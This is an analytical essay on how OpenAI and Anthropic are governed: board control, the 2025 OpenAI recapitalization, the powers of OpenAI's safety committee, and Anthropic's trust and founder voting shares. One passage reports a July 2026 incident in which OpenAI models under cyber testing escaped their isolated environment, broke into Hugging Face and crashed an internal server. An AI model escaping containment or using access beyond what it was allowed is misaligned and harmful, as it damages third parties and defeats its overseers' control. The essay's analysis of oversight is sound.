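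One can also argue that the board itself needed a check. Its directors answered to no shareholders, and they had discussed handing OpenAI's leadership to a competitor. When executives warned them that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever confirmed this exchange under oath and said he had disagreed. Toner's view was defensible because a charity's director has a duty to its mission, not to the company's survival. But employees had good reason to resist it, and even those who distrusted Altman could decide that the board was the greater danger.

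On this account, the staff checked the board by restoring the executive it was trying to supervise. They could have opposed either side, but their jobs and shares gave them a much stronger reason to act against a threat to the company than against a chief executive who was making it more valuable.

### Command without votes

Altman got his job back in five days. Mark Zuckerberg could do the same at Meta by using his votes to replace the directors, without anyone else's agreement. Altman needed employees to threaten to leave, Microsoft to offer them jobs and three hostile directors to give in. He also had to accept an investigation and spend more than three months off the board.

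Altman's power depended on conditions that could change. In November 2023 rivals were competing for OpenAI's staff, a large share sale was pending, and Microsoft was ready to hire the whole workforce. If employees had already sold their shares, or if Microsoft had backed Murati, the directors might have held out. Altman wrote on his return that his leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me."

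The staff's support for Altman does not show that they would have obeyed an improper order from him. They wanted him back as chief executive of a company they hoped to preserve, and nobody was asking them to misuse a model. But his return made dismissing him riskier for a later board, because the new directors had seen what happened to the old ones.

Four directors had enough votes to dismiss Altman, but to make the dismissal last they also needed a successor who would keep the job, enough engineers to run the company and continued access to Microsoft's computers. Counting votes would not have shown whether they had these.

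## OpenAI since the 2025 recapitalization: a foundation that appoints the board

In October 2025, two years after its nonprofit board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director of the Group. By September 2026, the Foundation's board had eleven directors, and it had appointed nine of them as the Group's entire board.

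### What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

New investors disliked the old cap on their returns. According to The Fletcher School, the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 would have become debt unless the company converted to a more ordinary business without profit caps.

OpenAI's first plan, published in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit as a minority shareholder that ran charitable projects but did not control the company. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, could challenge the plan because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). After both offices intervened, OpenAI announced in May 2025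 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

The deal closed on 28 October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of campaigners and former OpenAI staff who had opposed the original plan, compared the old and new arrangements. The main changes were these:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's money | About 2% of the equity, by press reports, and all profits above the caps | 26% of the equity, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more |
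| Its control | Direct management of the company | Appointment of the Group's directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern, and outside Microsoft's license | No special right |
| Priority of the mission | Above profit in every decision | Above profit in safety and security decisions only |

Microsoft held roughly 27% at closing, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The warrant gives the Foundation an undisclosed number of extra shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

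These percentages have since fallen. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all of it bought newly issued stock, the earlier shareholders kept 730/852 of the company, or 85.7%. That would cut the Foundation's stake to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion. A later update from Not For Private Gain (2026) gives the same estimate. Microsoft would have about 23.1% if it bought none of the new shares.

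Critics think the nonprofit sold its rights for far too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, put the loss at more than $250 billion in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. The estimate depends heavily on how likely OpenAI was to earn more than the caps allowed. OpenAI argued that capped profits had made sense when a single developer seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not among many competitors. The right to profits above the caps was worth little if competition holds profits down, but a great deal if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its investors hope. OpenAI has not published the full terms of the caps, so outsiders cannot calculate the loss properly. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal before she decided not to object.

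### Who picks the directors

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, the Class N stock. This control does not depend on the size of its stake, so it kept control when that stake fell from 26% to about 22%. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed as a condition of the deal, only the Foundation's board, not Microsoft or any other shareholder, can appoint the Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds this stock.

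The Foundation can also remove the Group's directors at any time. The Group's charter lets shareholders remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on a board of nine.

Even removing a director would be difficult. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the March 2026 estimates are right, holders other than the Foundation and Microsoft have about 55% of the votes. Removing a director whom the Foundation supports would take Microsoft's votes and about four fifths of theirs. If shareholders did remove a director they considered too cautious, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

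The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the company or create most kinds of new stock that would carry votes for directors. It also needs approval for any charter or bylaw amendment that would particularly harm the Class N holder. Microsoft and the other investors could not vote to end the Foundation's control, even if they all agreed.

Under the memorandum, the Foundation's directors can decide to give that control away by surrendering the Class N stock. They must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to the loss of the Foundation's appointment right, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the plan. The notice requirement does not give him a veto, so he would have to go to court if he thought the directors were betraying the charity's mission, to which they owe their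 fiduciary duties.

The Foundation's directors still choose their own successors, with no outside vote. The bylaws of January 2016 let a majority of them add or remove members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. If the same rule still applies, six of today's eleven directors can decide who sits on both boards and can choose colleagues who will keep them in place.

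This arrangement guards against takeovers as well as greedy investors. The Financial Times reported in February 2025, soon after Elon Musk led a bid for OpenAI, that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to prevent him from taking control. Not For Private Gain concluded from this that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal to the company first, their appointment power mainly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

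### Nine people on both boards

The table lists the two boards after the appointments of July and September 2026. The last column gives the commercial ties that Not For Private Gain identified before the September appointment.

| Director | Foundation | Group | Commercial tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Yes | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
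| Sam Altman | Yes | Yes | OpenAI's chief executive, with investments in some of its partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | Yes | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | Yes | None listed |
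| David Vélez | Yes | Yes | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Yes | Runs BNY, a customer |
| Zico Kolter | Yes | Observer | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | Yes | Observer | Joined after the list appeared |

All nine of the Group's directors sit on the Foundation's board, where they hold nine of the eleven votes. The other two members, Kolter and Christiano, could win a vote against them only if at least four of the nine sided with them.

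Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The attorneys general insisted that the committee's chair stay off the Group's board. He can attend all meetings of the Group's board and its committees, but he cannot vote. He receives the information the Group's directors regularly get and anything else they are given on safety and security.

Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 on similar terms, as a director of the Foundation and a non-voting observer at the Group, Stokel-Walker reported. Delaware had required the Foundation to have at least two directors without seats on the Group's board within a year of the deal, and his appointment came about a month before that deadline. California's memorandum called for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter, which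 seems to mean that one of the existing directors would leave the Group's board. OpenAI's description of the plan had also suggested this. Adding a new director instead gave the Foundation a second member without a seat on the Group's board but left the number of shared directors at nine.

### Six votes to dismiss Altman, three to protect him

In November 2023, four of the six directors were enough to dismiss Altman. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 set a stricter rule, requiring two thirds of the Group's nonemployee directors to agree, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The change was revealed in Musk's lawsuit by an analysis from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. Musk had an interest in making Altman look unaccountable, but OpenAI's lawyers also had the bylaws and could have corrected a plain misreading.

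Altman is the only employee on the Group's board, so eight directors can vote on removing him. Removal requires two thirds of them, which means six votes, so any three can block it.

Before Vélez and Vince joined in July 2026, only six directors could vote on whether to dismiss Altman. Four votes were enough to dismiss him, and three were enough to keep him. Since the two joined, dismissing him takes six votes, while three are still enough to keep him.

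Only three of the eight have no commercial tie on Not For Private Gain's list, so at least three of the other five would have to vote against Altman. A tie to OpenAI is not necessarily a tie to him. A bank that relies on OpenAI's models might be quicker than most to want a reckless chief executive gone. But a director whose own company builds on those models also has reasons to avoid another week like the one in 2023.

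There is a longer way round. The Foundation's board can remove the directors who are protecting Altman and appoint others who will dismiss him. Kolter and Christiano can vote on that, although they have no vote on Altman's job at the Group. If the Foundation still decides by simple majority and everyone votes, the numbers are:

| Route | Needed to dismiss Altman | Needed to protect him |
|---|---|---|
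| A vote of the Group's board | 6 of the 8 nonemployee directors | 3 of those 8 |
| The Foundation first replaces the Group's directors | 6 of the Foundation's 11 directors | 6 of the 11, counting Altman himself |

Both routes take six people, but in the second only four need to be on the Group's board, if Kolter and Christiano join them. Three friendly directors can protect Altman at a single meeting of the Group's board, but he needs five allies on the Foundation's board, plus his own vote, to stop the Foundation from forcing him out.

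That makes him much easier to remove permanently than Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, though the staff could again refuse to accept his removal. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) saw little chance of another dramatic firing and described the new board as pressing for investor returns.

### The committee that can stop a release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards. In ordinary cases, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker described.

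The Safety and Security Committee can overrule him by demanding further safeguards or halting a release, even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The California memorandum also required the Group and the Foundation to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. The attorney general must receive a copy of the contract and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

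This power lets the committee block decisions, but not tell engineers what to build or decide who gets computing time. If Altman wanted to sell a dangerous model to the public over his staff's objections, the committee could stop him. If he lent an unreleased model to a political ally, the committee would first have to learn of it and then treat it as a safety or security matter, which it could reasonably do because its remit extends to how OpenAI develops and deploys models. An instruction to tilt ChatGPT's answers toward a candidate seems further from that remit. How far the committee's power extends in these cases depends on how OpenAI interprets "safety and security," and it has not published its interpretation.

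On safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is a stronger duty than public benefit corporations normally impose. On everything else, directors may balance the mission against profit. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not expressly extend to other areas where mission and profit conflict, such as lobbying.

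The committee has used its power at least twice. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or data before its final review. He recalled no pushback from the company. Not For Private Gain, which published these extracts, noted that the dates of the delays and the reasons for them remain unknown. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether the committee overrode Altman on a launch he badly wanted or postponed one by a few days with his approval.

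Kolter was speaking in May, so neither formal request can explain the training pauses of August and September 2026 or the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which The Wall Street Journal reported in late September. Not For Private Gain described the August pause, which affected some of OpenAI's work on its Astra models, as a step the company took after judging that Astra might have reached a critical level of cyber capability.

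The summer's most serious incident showed that the committee depends on what others tell it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required." After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack that followed.

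Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. Kolter is entitled to the information the Group's directors receive, but staff were making these decisions within days, and the directors may not have known either. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation afterward.

The written standards also have gaps. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the Preparedness Framework in September 2026, OpenAI had not revised it since April 2025. The framework contained no specific safeguards for models at the critical level because OpenAI had meant to add them before any model reached it. On 1 September OpenAI placed Astra at that level for cyber capability with the update still unfinished, though it had promised one in August. Until OpenAI puts the safeguards in writing, the committee has fewer standards to hold the chief executive to,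 and he has more room to decide for himself what is safe enough.

OpenAI had published a second policy in May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million under California law. But the framework mostly concerns models that OpenAI deploys externally, while the Preparedness Framework also applies to models used inside the company. The policy backed by legal penalties is therefore the less useful of the two against an insider who misuses a model before its release.

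### Is the Foundation's control real?

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group that had also criticized the handling of the 2023 crisis, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). He said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. That was a little overstated, since the old board had tried to dismiss the chief executive, and Kolter has since testified to two smaller examples. Weissman's doubt about the present board is harder to answer. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

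The shared directors answer only to the mission when they act for the Foundation, but may weigh shareholders' returns in most decisions they make for the Group. If the Group wanted to release a product quickly and the Foundation's interest lay in waiting, the same nine people would have to represent both sides. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance." This argument has some merit, because the directors in 2023 knew too little about the company they were supervising, and directors who sit on both boards at least see its budgets and plans. The attorneys general accepted the overlap but required annual training on the separate duties, which the Group's own chief compliance officer provides with outside counsel.

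The second worry is that the prospect of profit could sway the directors. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," but she thought the settlement offered stronger protection than the earlier proposals. The Foundation's stake grows with the Group's value, and the warrant pays out only after very rapid growth. The stake at closing implied that the whole company was worth about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise in the share price would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion, even if it issued no new stock. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that such a large potential gain could bias the safety committee toward speed.

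OpenAI presents the same link as an advantage. In an earlier statement on the plan, it said that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the company and that the mission would always guide safety decisions. The old nonprofit also stood to gain if OpenAI became enormously profitable, so the temptation is not entirely new, but it is more immediate. The nonprofit used to collect its main reward only after investors had reached their caps, whereas now every rise in the Group's value makes the Foundation richer.

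The public can inspect very little of this. OpenAI has not released the 2024 resolution that defines the safety committee's authority, the contract that secures its approval right or the full terms of the warrant. It did not answer when CalMatters asked what would keep the Foundation independent (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). The Group must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and the first report is due around the deal's anniversary in October 2026.

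In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the Group, although it had hired people to give away money. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." He was answering a question about research staff and may have been speaking loosely, but this is a strange description of a body with the power to halt the company's releases. Without its own staff, a committee of part-time directors would struggle to check the work of thousands of employees.

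The attorneys general answered such doubts by pointing to the concessions they had won and their power to sue. Jennings said that OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security" and warned that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom." California's Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions to protect the charity's assets and put safety first. Senior executives of the Group must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute over it.

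In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said that many of its critics' legal arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts."

The attorneys general are the only outsiders who can hold the Foundation's directors to their mission. They could sue if the directors kept someone in charge who was plainly working against that mission, but they cannot appoint a director, and a lawsuit would be too slow to stop an improper order. Both are elected politicians, and their successors may take less interest in OpenAI or be allies of whoever benefits from its misuse.

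### What a stock-market listing could change

Musk had asked the court to unwind the conversion. He lost in May 2026, and KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that he planned to appeal. OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner, according to a CNBC report cited by Not For Private Gain.

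A public listing need not weaken the Foundation's control, because new shares would reduce its stake but not its right to appoint directors. If the Group sold new stock equal to 5% of the enlarged company, for instance, the Foundation's stake would fall from about 22.3% to 21.2%, and it would still appoint every director. The Group would probably count as a controlled company, because one holder would choose the whole board. But its promises to the attorneys general would still require an independent majority on the board and wholly independent committees for audit, pay and nominations. The Group's board decides which of its members are independent.

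Investors or their bankers might press for a vote on some of the directors, or for limits on the safety committee's power to delay a product that the company had promised the market. Giving investors a vote would need the Foundation's written approval, and limiting the committee's power could require a new contract between the Foundation and the Group. The Foundation directors approving either change would include the nine who run the Group. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contract would survive the listing.

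The shareholders' power to remove directors could also become more important. Microsoft's stake is now large enough to block a removal that the Foundation opposes. If Microsoft sold its shares after the listing, big investment funds could hold more of the deciding votes. They would still need two thirds of all votes to remove a director, and the Foundation would still name the replacement.

The Foundation's stake could also shrink under OpenAI's proposal that several AI companies each give the federal government 5% of their equity. OpenAI has not made clear whether its own contribution would come from new or existing shares. If the Foundation supplied all of it, the Foundation's estimated stake would fall from 22.3% to 17.3%, and other shareholders' stakes would not change.

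Going public would require the Group to disclose more. Its prospectus would have to set out the rights of each class of stock and identify the largest holders, and the Group would have to file its charter and bylaws. Outsiders could then read the two-thirds rule on Altman's dismissal. They might also see the safety committee's contract, if securities lawyers judged it important enough to investors.

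## Anthropic: a trust that elects the board and founders who hold the vote

Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, divides control between its seven co-founders and a trust. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors and generally cannot vote on anything else. The co-founders vote through an entity called Founder LLC, which cannot vote on those four directors but casts 50.1% of the votes on most other matters that shareholders decide.

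OpenAI's Foundation also appoints directors, but nine of the Foundation's own eleven directors make up the company's board. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the board they elect. Whether this makes them a real check on the chief executive, Dario Amodei, depends on who the trustees are, how much they find out and whether the founders can remove them.

### A trust that serves a purpose

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim. Most trusts instead hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect their interests. Anthropic said in a 2023 statement that the trust shares the company's aim of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company's 2021 charter had given the aim as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026). Both versions are so broad that trustees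 have to rely mostly on their own judgment.

Anthropic's case for the trust is that the public cannot hold a company's directors to account. Delaware lets the directors of a public benefit corporation weigh the public's interests, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves through contracts, but members of the public have no contract with an AI developer whose model harms them. Anthropic therefore wanted people without shares to choose some of the directors. It had in mind cases such as a company racing to be first to market without checking its models for catastrophic risks, and did not expect the trustees to interfere in ordinary business.

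The trustees' main power is to elect and remove directors. Anthropic must also notify them of certain actions that could greatly change the company. The trustees can't veto these actions, so to stop one they would have to persuade the directors or replace them in time. They also advise management and often attend board meetings, according to Weinberg and Pau (2026) in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Attending gives them a chance to notice problems they might miss if they only met separately.

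Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors in consultation with Anthropic, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. They earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but receive no shares.

Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July 2026; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported that Anthropic announced Stubbs's appointment on 21 October. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* reported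 that he filled one of two vacancies, so one of the five places remained empty.

### Nearly three years to reach a majority

In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trust would gain seats in stages as time passed and the company raised money. Anthropic argued that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that a gradual start would let it correct mistakes in an experimental design. It had sketched an earlier version of the trust in 2021, but that version was not due to elect its first director until 2023.

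The trust put Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, on the board in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. On 14 April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board.

Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, tried to work out which four of the seven directors Anthropic was counting as the trust's majority. Three were clearly Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. The fourth could have been Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official who had joined in February, but Anthropic had not credited the trust with his appointment. Kingston came to think the company was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, which would mean the majority included one of the founders the trust was supposed to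 check.

The trust-elected majority lasted less than six weeks. Kreps stepped down on 22 May, which by Kingston's count left three trust-elected directors on a board of six.

The listing documents give the trust a clearer claim to four of the seven board seats. Class F and Class A shareholders, voting together, elect the other three. A September draft assigned two of those seats to Dario and Daniela Amodei and the third to someone Anthropic had not yet named, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

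Besides the Amodeis, the prospectus lists Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan and Yasmin Razavi as directors. If the September plan still applied at the listing, these four hold the trust's seats. That would be surprising in Razavi's case, because shareholders previously elected her and she is a partner at Spark Capital, a venture firm whose funds own Anthropic stock.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also described one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the rest. If the trust needed anyone else's agreement to fill even one of its four seats, it would fully control only three of the board's seven, less than a majority.

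### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of common stock. The table combines the accounts in Mowshowitz's article and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | No |
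| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain special matters | No |

A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder transfers it to an unaffiliated buyer. Google and Amazon can own large stakes without influencing elections, but they can sell those stakes to people who will vote.

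Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing on 1 June 2026. Its first draft left control with the trust alone, and a later draft added the founders' Class F share, according to a lawyer's comparison of seven drafts in Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The lawyer advised other founders to secure similar control before selling shares to the public, because adding it afterward invites lawsuits.

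Anthropic's founders needed a special share because they had sold so much of the company to pay for computers and staff. Weinberg and Pau reported that Dario Amodei owned only about 2%, and that he had described the seven founders' stakes as roughly equal. After the offering, each founder has about 3.2% of the Class A shares and 1.6% of the total votes, according to Financial Express. Adding the Class F share gives the seven founders together:

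7 × 1.6% + 50.1% = 61.3% of the votes

The founders each own about 2% of the company, or roughly 14% together. Their combined share of the votes exceeds their ownership by about 47 percentage points, about the same gap as Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta. But Zuckerberg holds his extra votes alone, while Dario Amodei's own shares carry slightly fewer votes than his stake would suggest, and he has no more say over the Class F share than any other founder.

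New stock can dilute Zuckerberg's votes, but not the Class F share's 50.1%. In October 2026 Meta announced that it would distribute non-voting Class C shares, after abandoning plans for such shares in 2017. Legal 500 reported that a shareholder soon sued.

### How seven founders cast one vote

The members of Founder LLC run much of Anthropic. Besides the Amodeis, they are Tom Brown, the chief compute officer; Jack Clark, who leads the Anthropic Institute; Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer; Sam McCandlish, the chief architect; and Chris Olah, who leads research into how the models work internally. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reported that Benjamin Mann is not a member, although he has been at Anthropic since January 2021 and people often call him a co-founder.

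Each member has one vote, and a majority decides how Founder LLC casts the whole Class F share. Four people can therefore direct 50.1% of the votes. Each founder votes their own Class A shares independently.

If the founders cannot agree, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if holders of 60% of the Class A votes support a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes also count in favor. The Class A holders would therefore decide the outcome. The founders have about 22% of the Class A shares, so they would still have influence, but outside investors could outvote them.

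Seven people cannot tie on a yes-or-no question if they all vote, but they could fail to reach a majority if someone abstained or left, or if they were choosing among several candidates. Disagreement would matter more on any question that required more than a bare majority under the LLC's agreement. If a decision required five votes, a four-to-three split would leave it to the Class A holders, among whom the four would have about 13% and the three about 10%.

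The number of people needed to direct the share falls as founders leave:

| Members of Founder LLC | Votes needed to direct the Class F share |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |

A founder can lose membership by quitting the company, dying, selling too many shares or giving "cause" for removal. The special votes start to phase out only when two or fewer co-founders or their successors remain. Under the reported terms, the transition begins after 90 days with fewer than three eligible founders and lasts 450 days, but it is unconfirmed whether the final charter contains these periods.

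Two people could thus control most of the votes at a company that seven had controlled. That might take decades, because the Class F share has no time limit. Mowshowitz expected the share to last well beyond the date by which Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world. The founders would therefore have the special votes throughout the period when misuse of the company's models could do the most damage.

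After the Class F share ends, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report on KSL. Meta has a similar rule for when its Class B shares lose their majority. If Anthropic's trust still exists, buying up the stock won't give anyone control of the trust's four seats. Even if the trust's share has also ended, replacing four of the seven directors will take at least two annual meetings.

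Large American companies have mostly abandoned such staggered boards because they make directors less responsive to investors. Anthropic has often warned about AI falling into authoritarian hands, and a staggered board would slow a hostile buyer. It would equally slow shareholders who wanted to remove directors for tolerating misuse.

### What Dario Amodei can do alone

If Amodei wanted a version of Claude trained secretly to help one party win an election, he would not need a shareholder vote to order it. He is Anthropic's chief executive. The company had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

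The chief executive would need people to carry out his order, and other founders run several of the departments involved. Brown oversees computing and Kaplan oversees research. In November 2025 the chief technology officer and the chief architect reported to Daniela Amodei, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). An executive with a large stake, a vote in Founder LLC and a long friendship with the chief executive can object more safely than an ordinary engineer. But the founders cannot reverse his order through Founder LLC, which votes on shareholder matters, not training runs. They would have to refuse, persuade him or go to the board.

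Amodei could not protect himself by voting. He has 1.6% of the total votes, one of seven votes on the board, and one of seven votes on how to cast the Class F share. Even if his sister always backed him, he would need two more founders for a majority in that last vote.

An earlier charter gave the chief executive a tie-breaking vote on the board, but it is unconfirmed whether he kept it after the listing. The vote would help him more in passing measures he wanted than in blocking his own dismissal, because a tied motion fails anyway. If one director were absent and the others split three to three, he could use it to approve a budget or an acquisition.

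### Four founders against three

Imagine that Amodei and three other founders want to give the third general board seat to a close ally, and the remaining three founders object. The four can cast the Class F share and their own Class A shares:

50.1% + 4 × 1.6% = 56.5%

The three dissenters and every outside shareholder could muster at most 43.5%. The four would win even with all the public investors against them.

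If the founders won the vote, they would fill at most three of the seven board seats. Their voting majority alone would not let them approve a merger or appoint a chief executive, because both decisions need the board, and the trust elects most of its members.

Four hostile founders could also vote Amodei off the board, though he would remain chief executive until the directors dismissed him. Other shareholders cannot do this to Elon Musk at SpaceX because he holds most of the votes.

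Four people are harder to recruit for an improper plan than one, and any of the seven could warn the trustees. This protection weakens if the founders usually think alike. Reuters observed that the seven had stayed united since leaving OpenAI, and some had known each other for more than a decade. Their unity makes a damaging feud less likely, but it may make them slow to suspect one another of wrongdoing.

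### If the trust's directors dismiss Amodei

The trustees can dismiss the chief executive only through the board, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained. On a board of seven with everyone voting, the trust's four directors are just enough to dismiss Amodei if the other three support him.

Suppose the trustees heard that Amodei had a secret election model, and three of their four directors wanted him out but the fourth refused. The trustees could remove the fourth director, appoint someone else and have the board vote again. If the trust decides by majority, three of its four current trustees could do this. They would need evidence and a willing replacement, so the process could take days or weeks, and Amodei could continue giving orders during that time.

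The founders could not use their 50.1% to reverse the dismissal, because the Class F share carries no vote on the trust's directors. This is the clearest difference from Meta, where Zuckerberg could replace the whole board and have himself reinstated. Amodei might keep some influence, because four founders could reelect him as a director and dismissal without cause is not among the reported grounds for losing a vote in Founder LLC.

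He could also try to return with the staff's help, as Sam Altman did at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's other founders lead its computing and research, and the directors could not easily replace him with the company's president because she is his sister. If the founders and their best researchers threatened to leave, the directors might give in, as OpenAI's did. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online post, includes a similar warning based on OpenAI's experience.

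However, Anthropic's founders would lose more by walking out than OpenAI's staff would have. Founders who quit can lose their place in Founder LLC. If five left for good and had no successors, the remaining two would be too few to keep the special votes.

Employees would also have to consider their shares. Most holders cannot sell for 180 days after the listing, apart from staged early releases, so a crisis in that period could lower the value of their shares before they could sell. OpenAI's pending share sale gave its employees a similar reason to want Altman back.

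The trust's directors have some advantages over OpenAI's old board. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have all held senior jobs in large organizations, and the trustees could support them publicly. Because Anthropic is now listed, the directors would also have to tell investors promptly about the dismissal. They would still need a successor whom the staff would follow.

### If the founders try to weaken the trust

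Founders who feared dismissal might first try to take away the trust's power. Doing so through an ordinary charter amendment would be difficult because the trust elects most of the directors who would have to propose it. As the only Class T shareholder, the trust could also generally veto any reduction in its special rights.

Under "failsafe" provisions that Anthropic disclosed in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could also alter the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Lawyers who had helped design the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the failsafe protected shareholders against the trustees' actions. The required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful and the company gained experience.

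Anthropic defended the provision, which lets shareholders abolish the trust, as prudent. Few people design a new institution correctly at the first attempt, and trustees who misused their power might never agree to a reform. But the trust exists partly to resist shareholders, so the provision weakens it in the very disputes Anthropic created it for.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, made this criticism in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Company charters were available from Delaware, but the trust agreement was a separate document that Anthropic had not published. Outsiders therefore could not tell how large the supermajority was or whether the trustees could act against shareholders' wishes. The supermajority threshold was later reported to be 85% of the votes.

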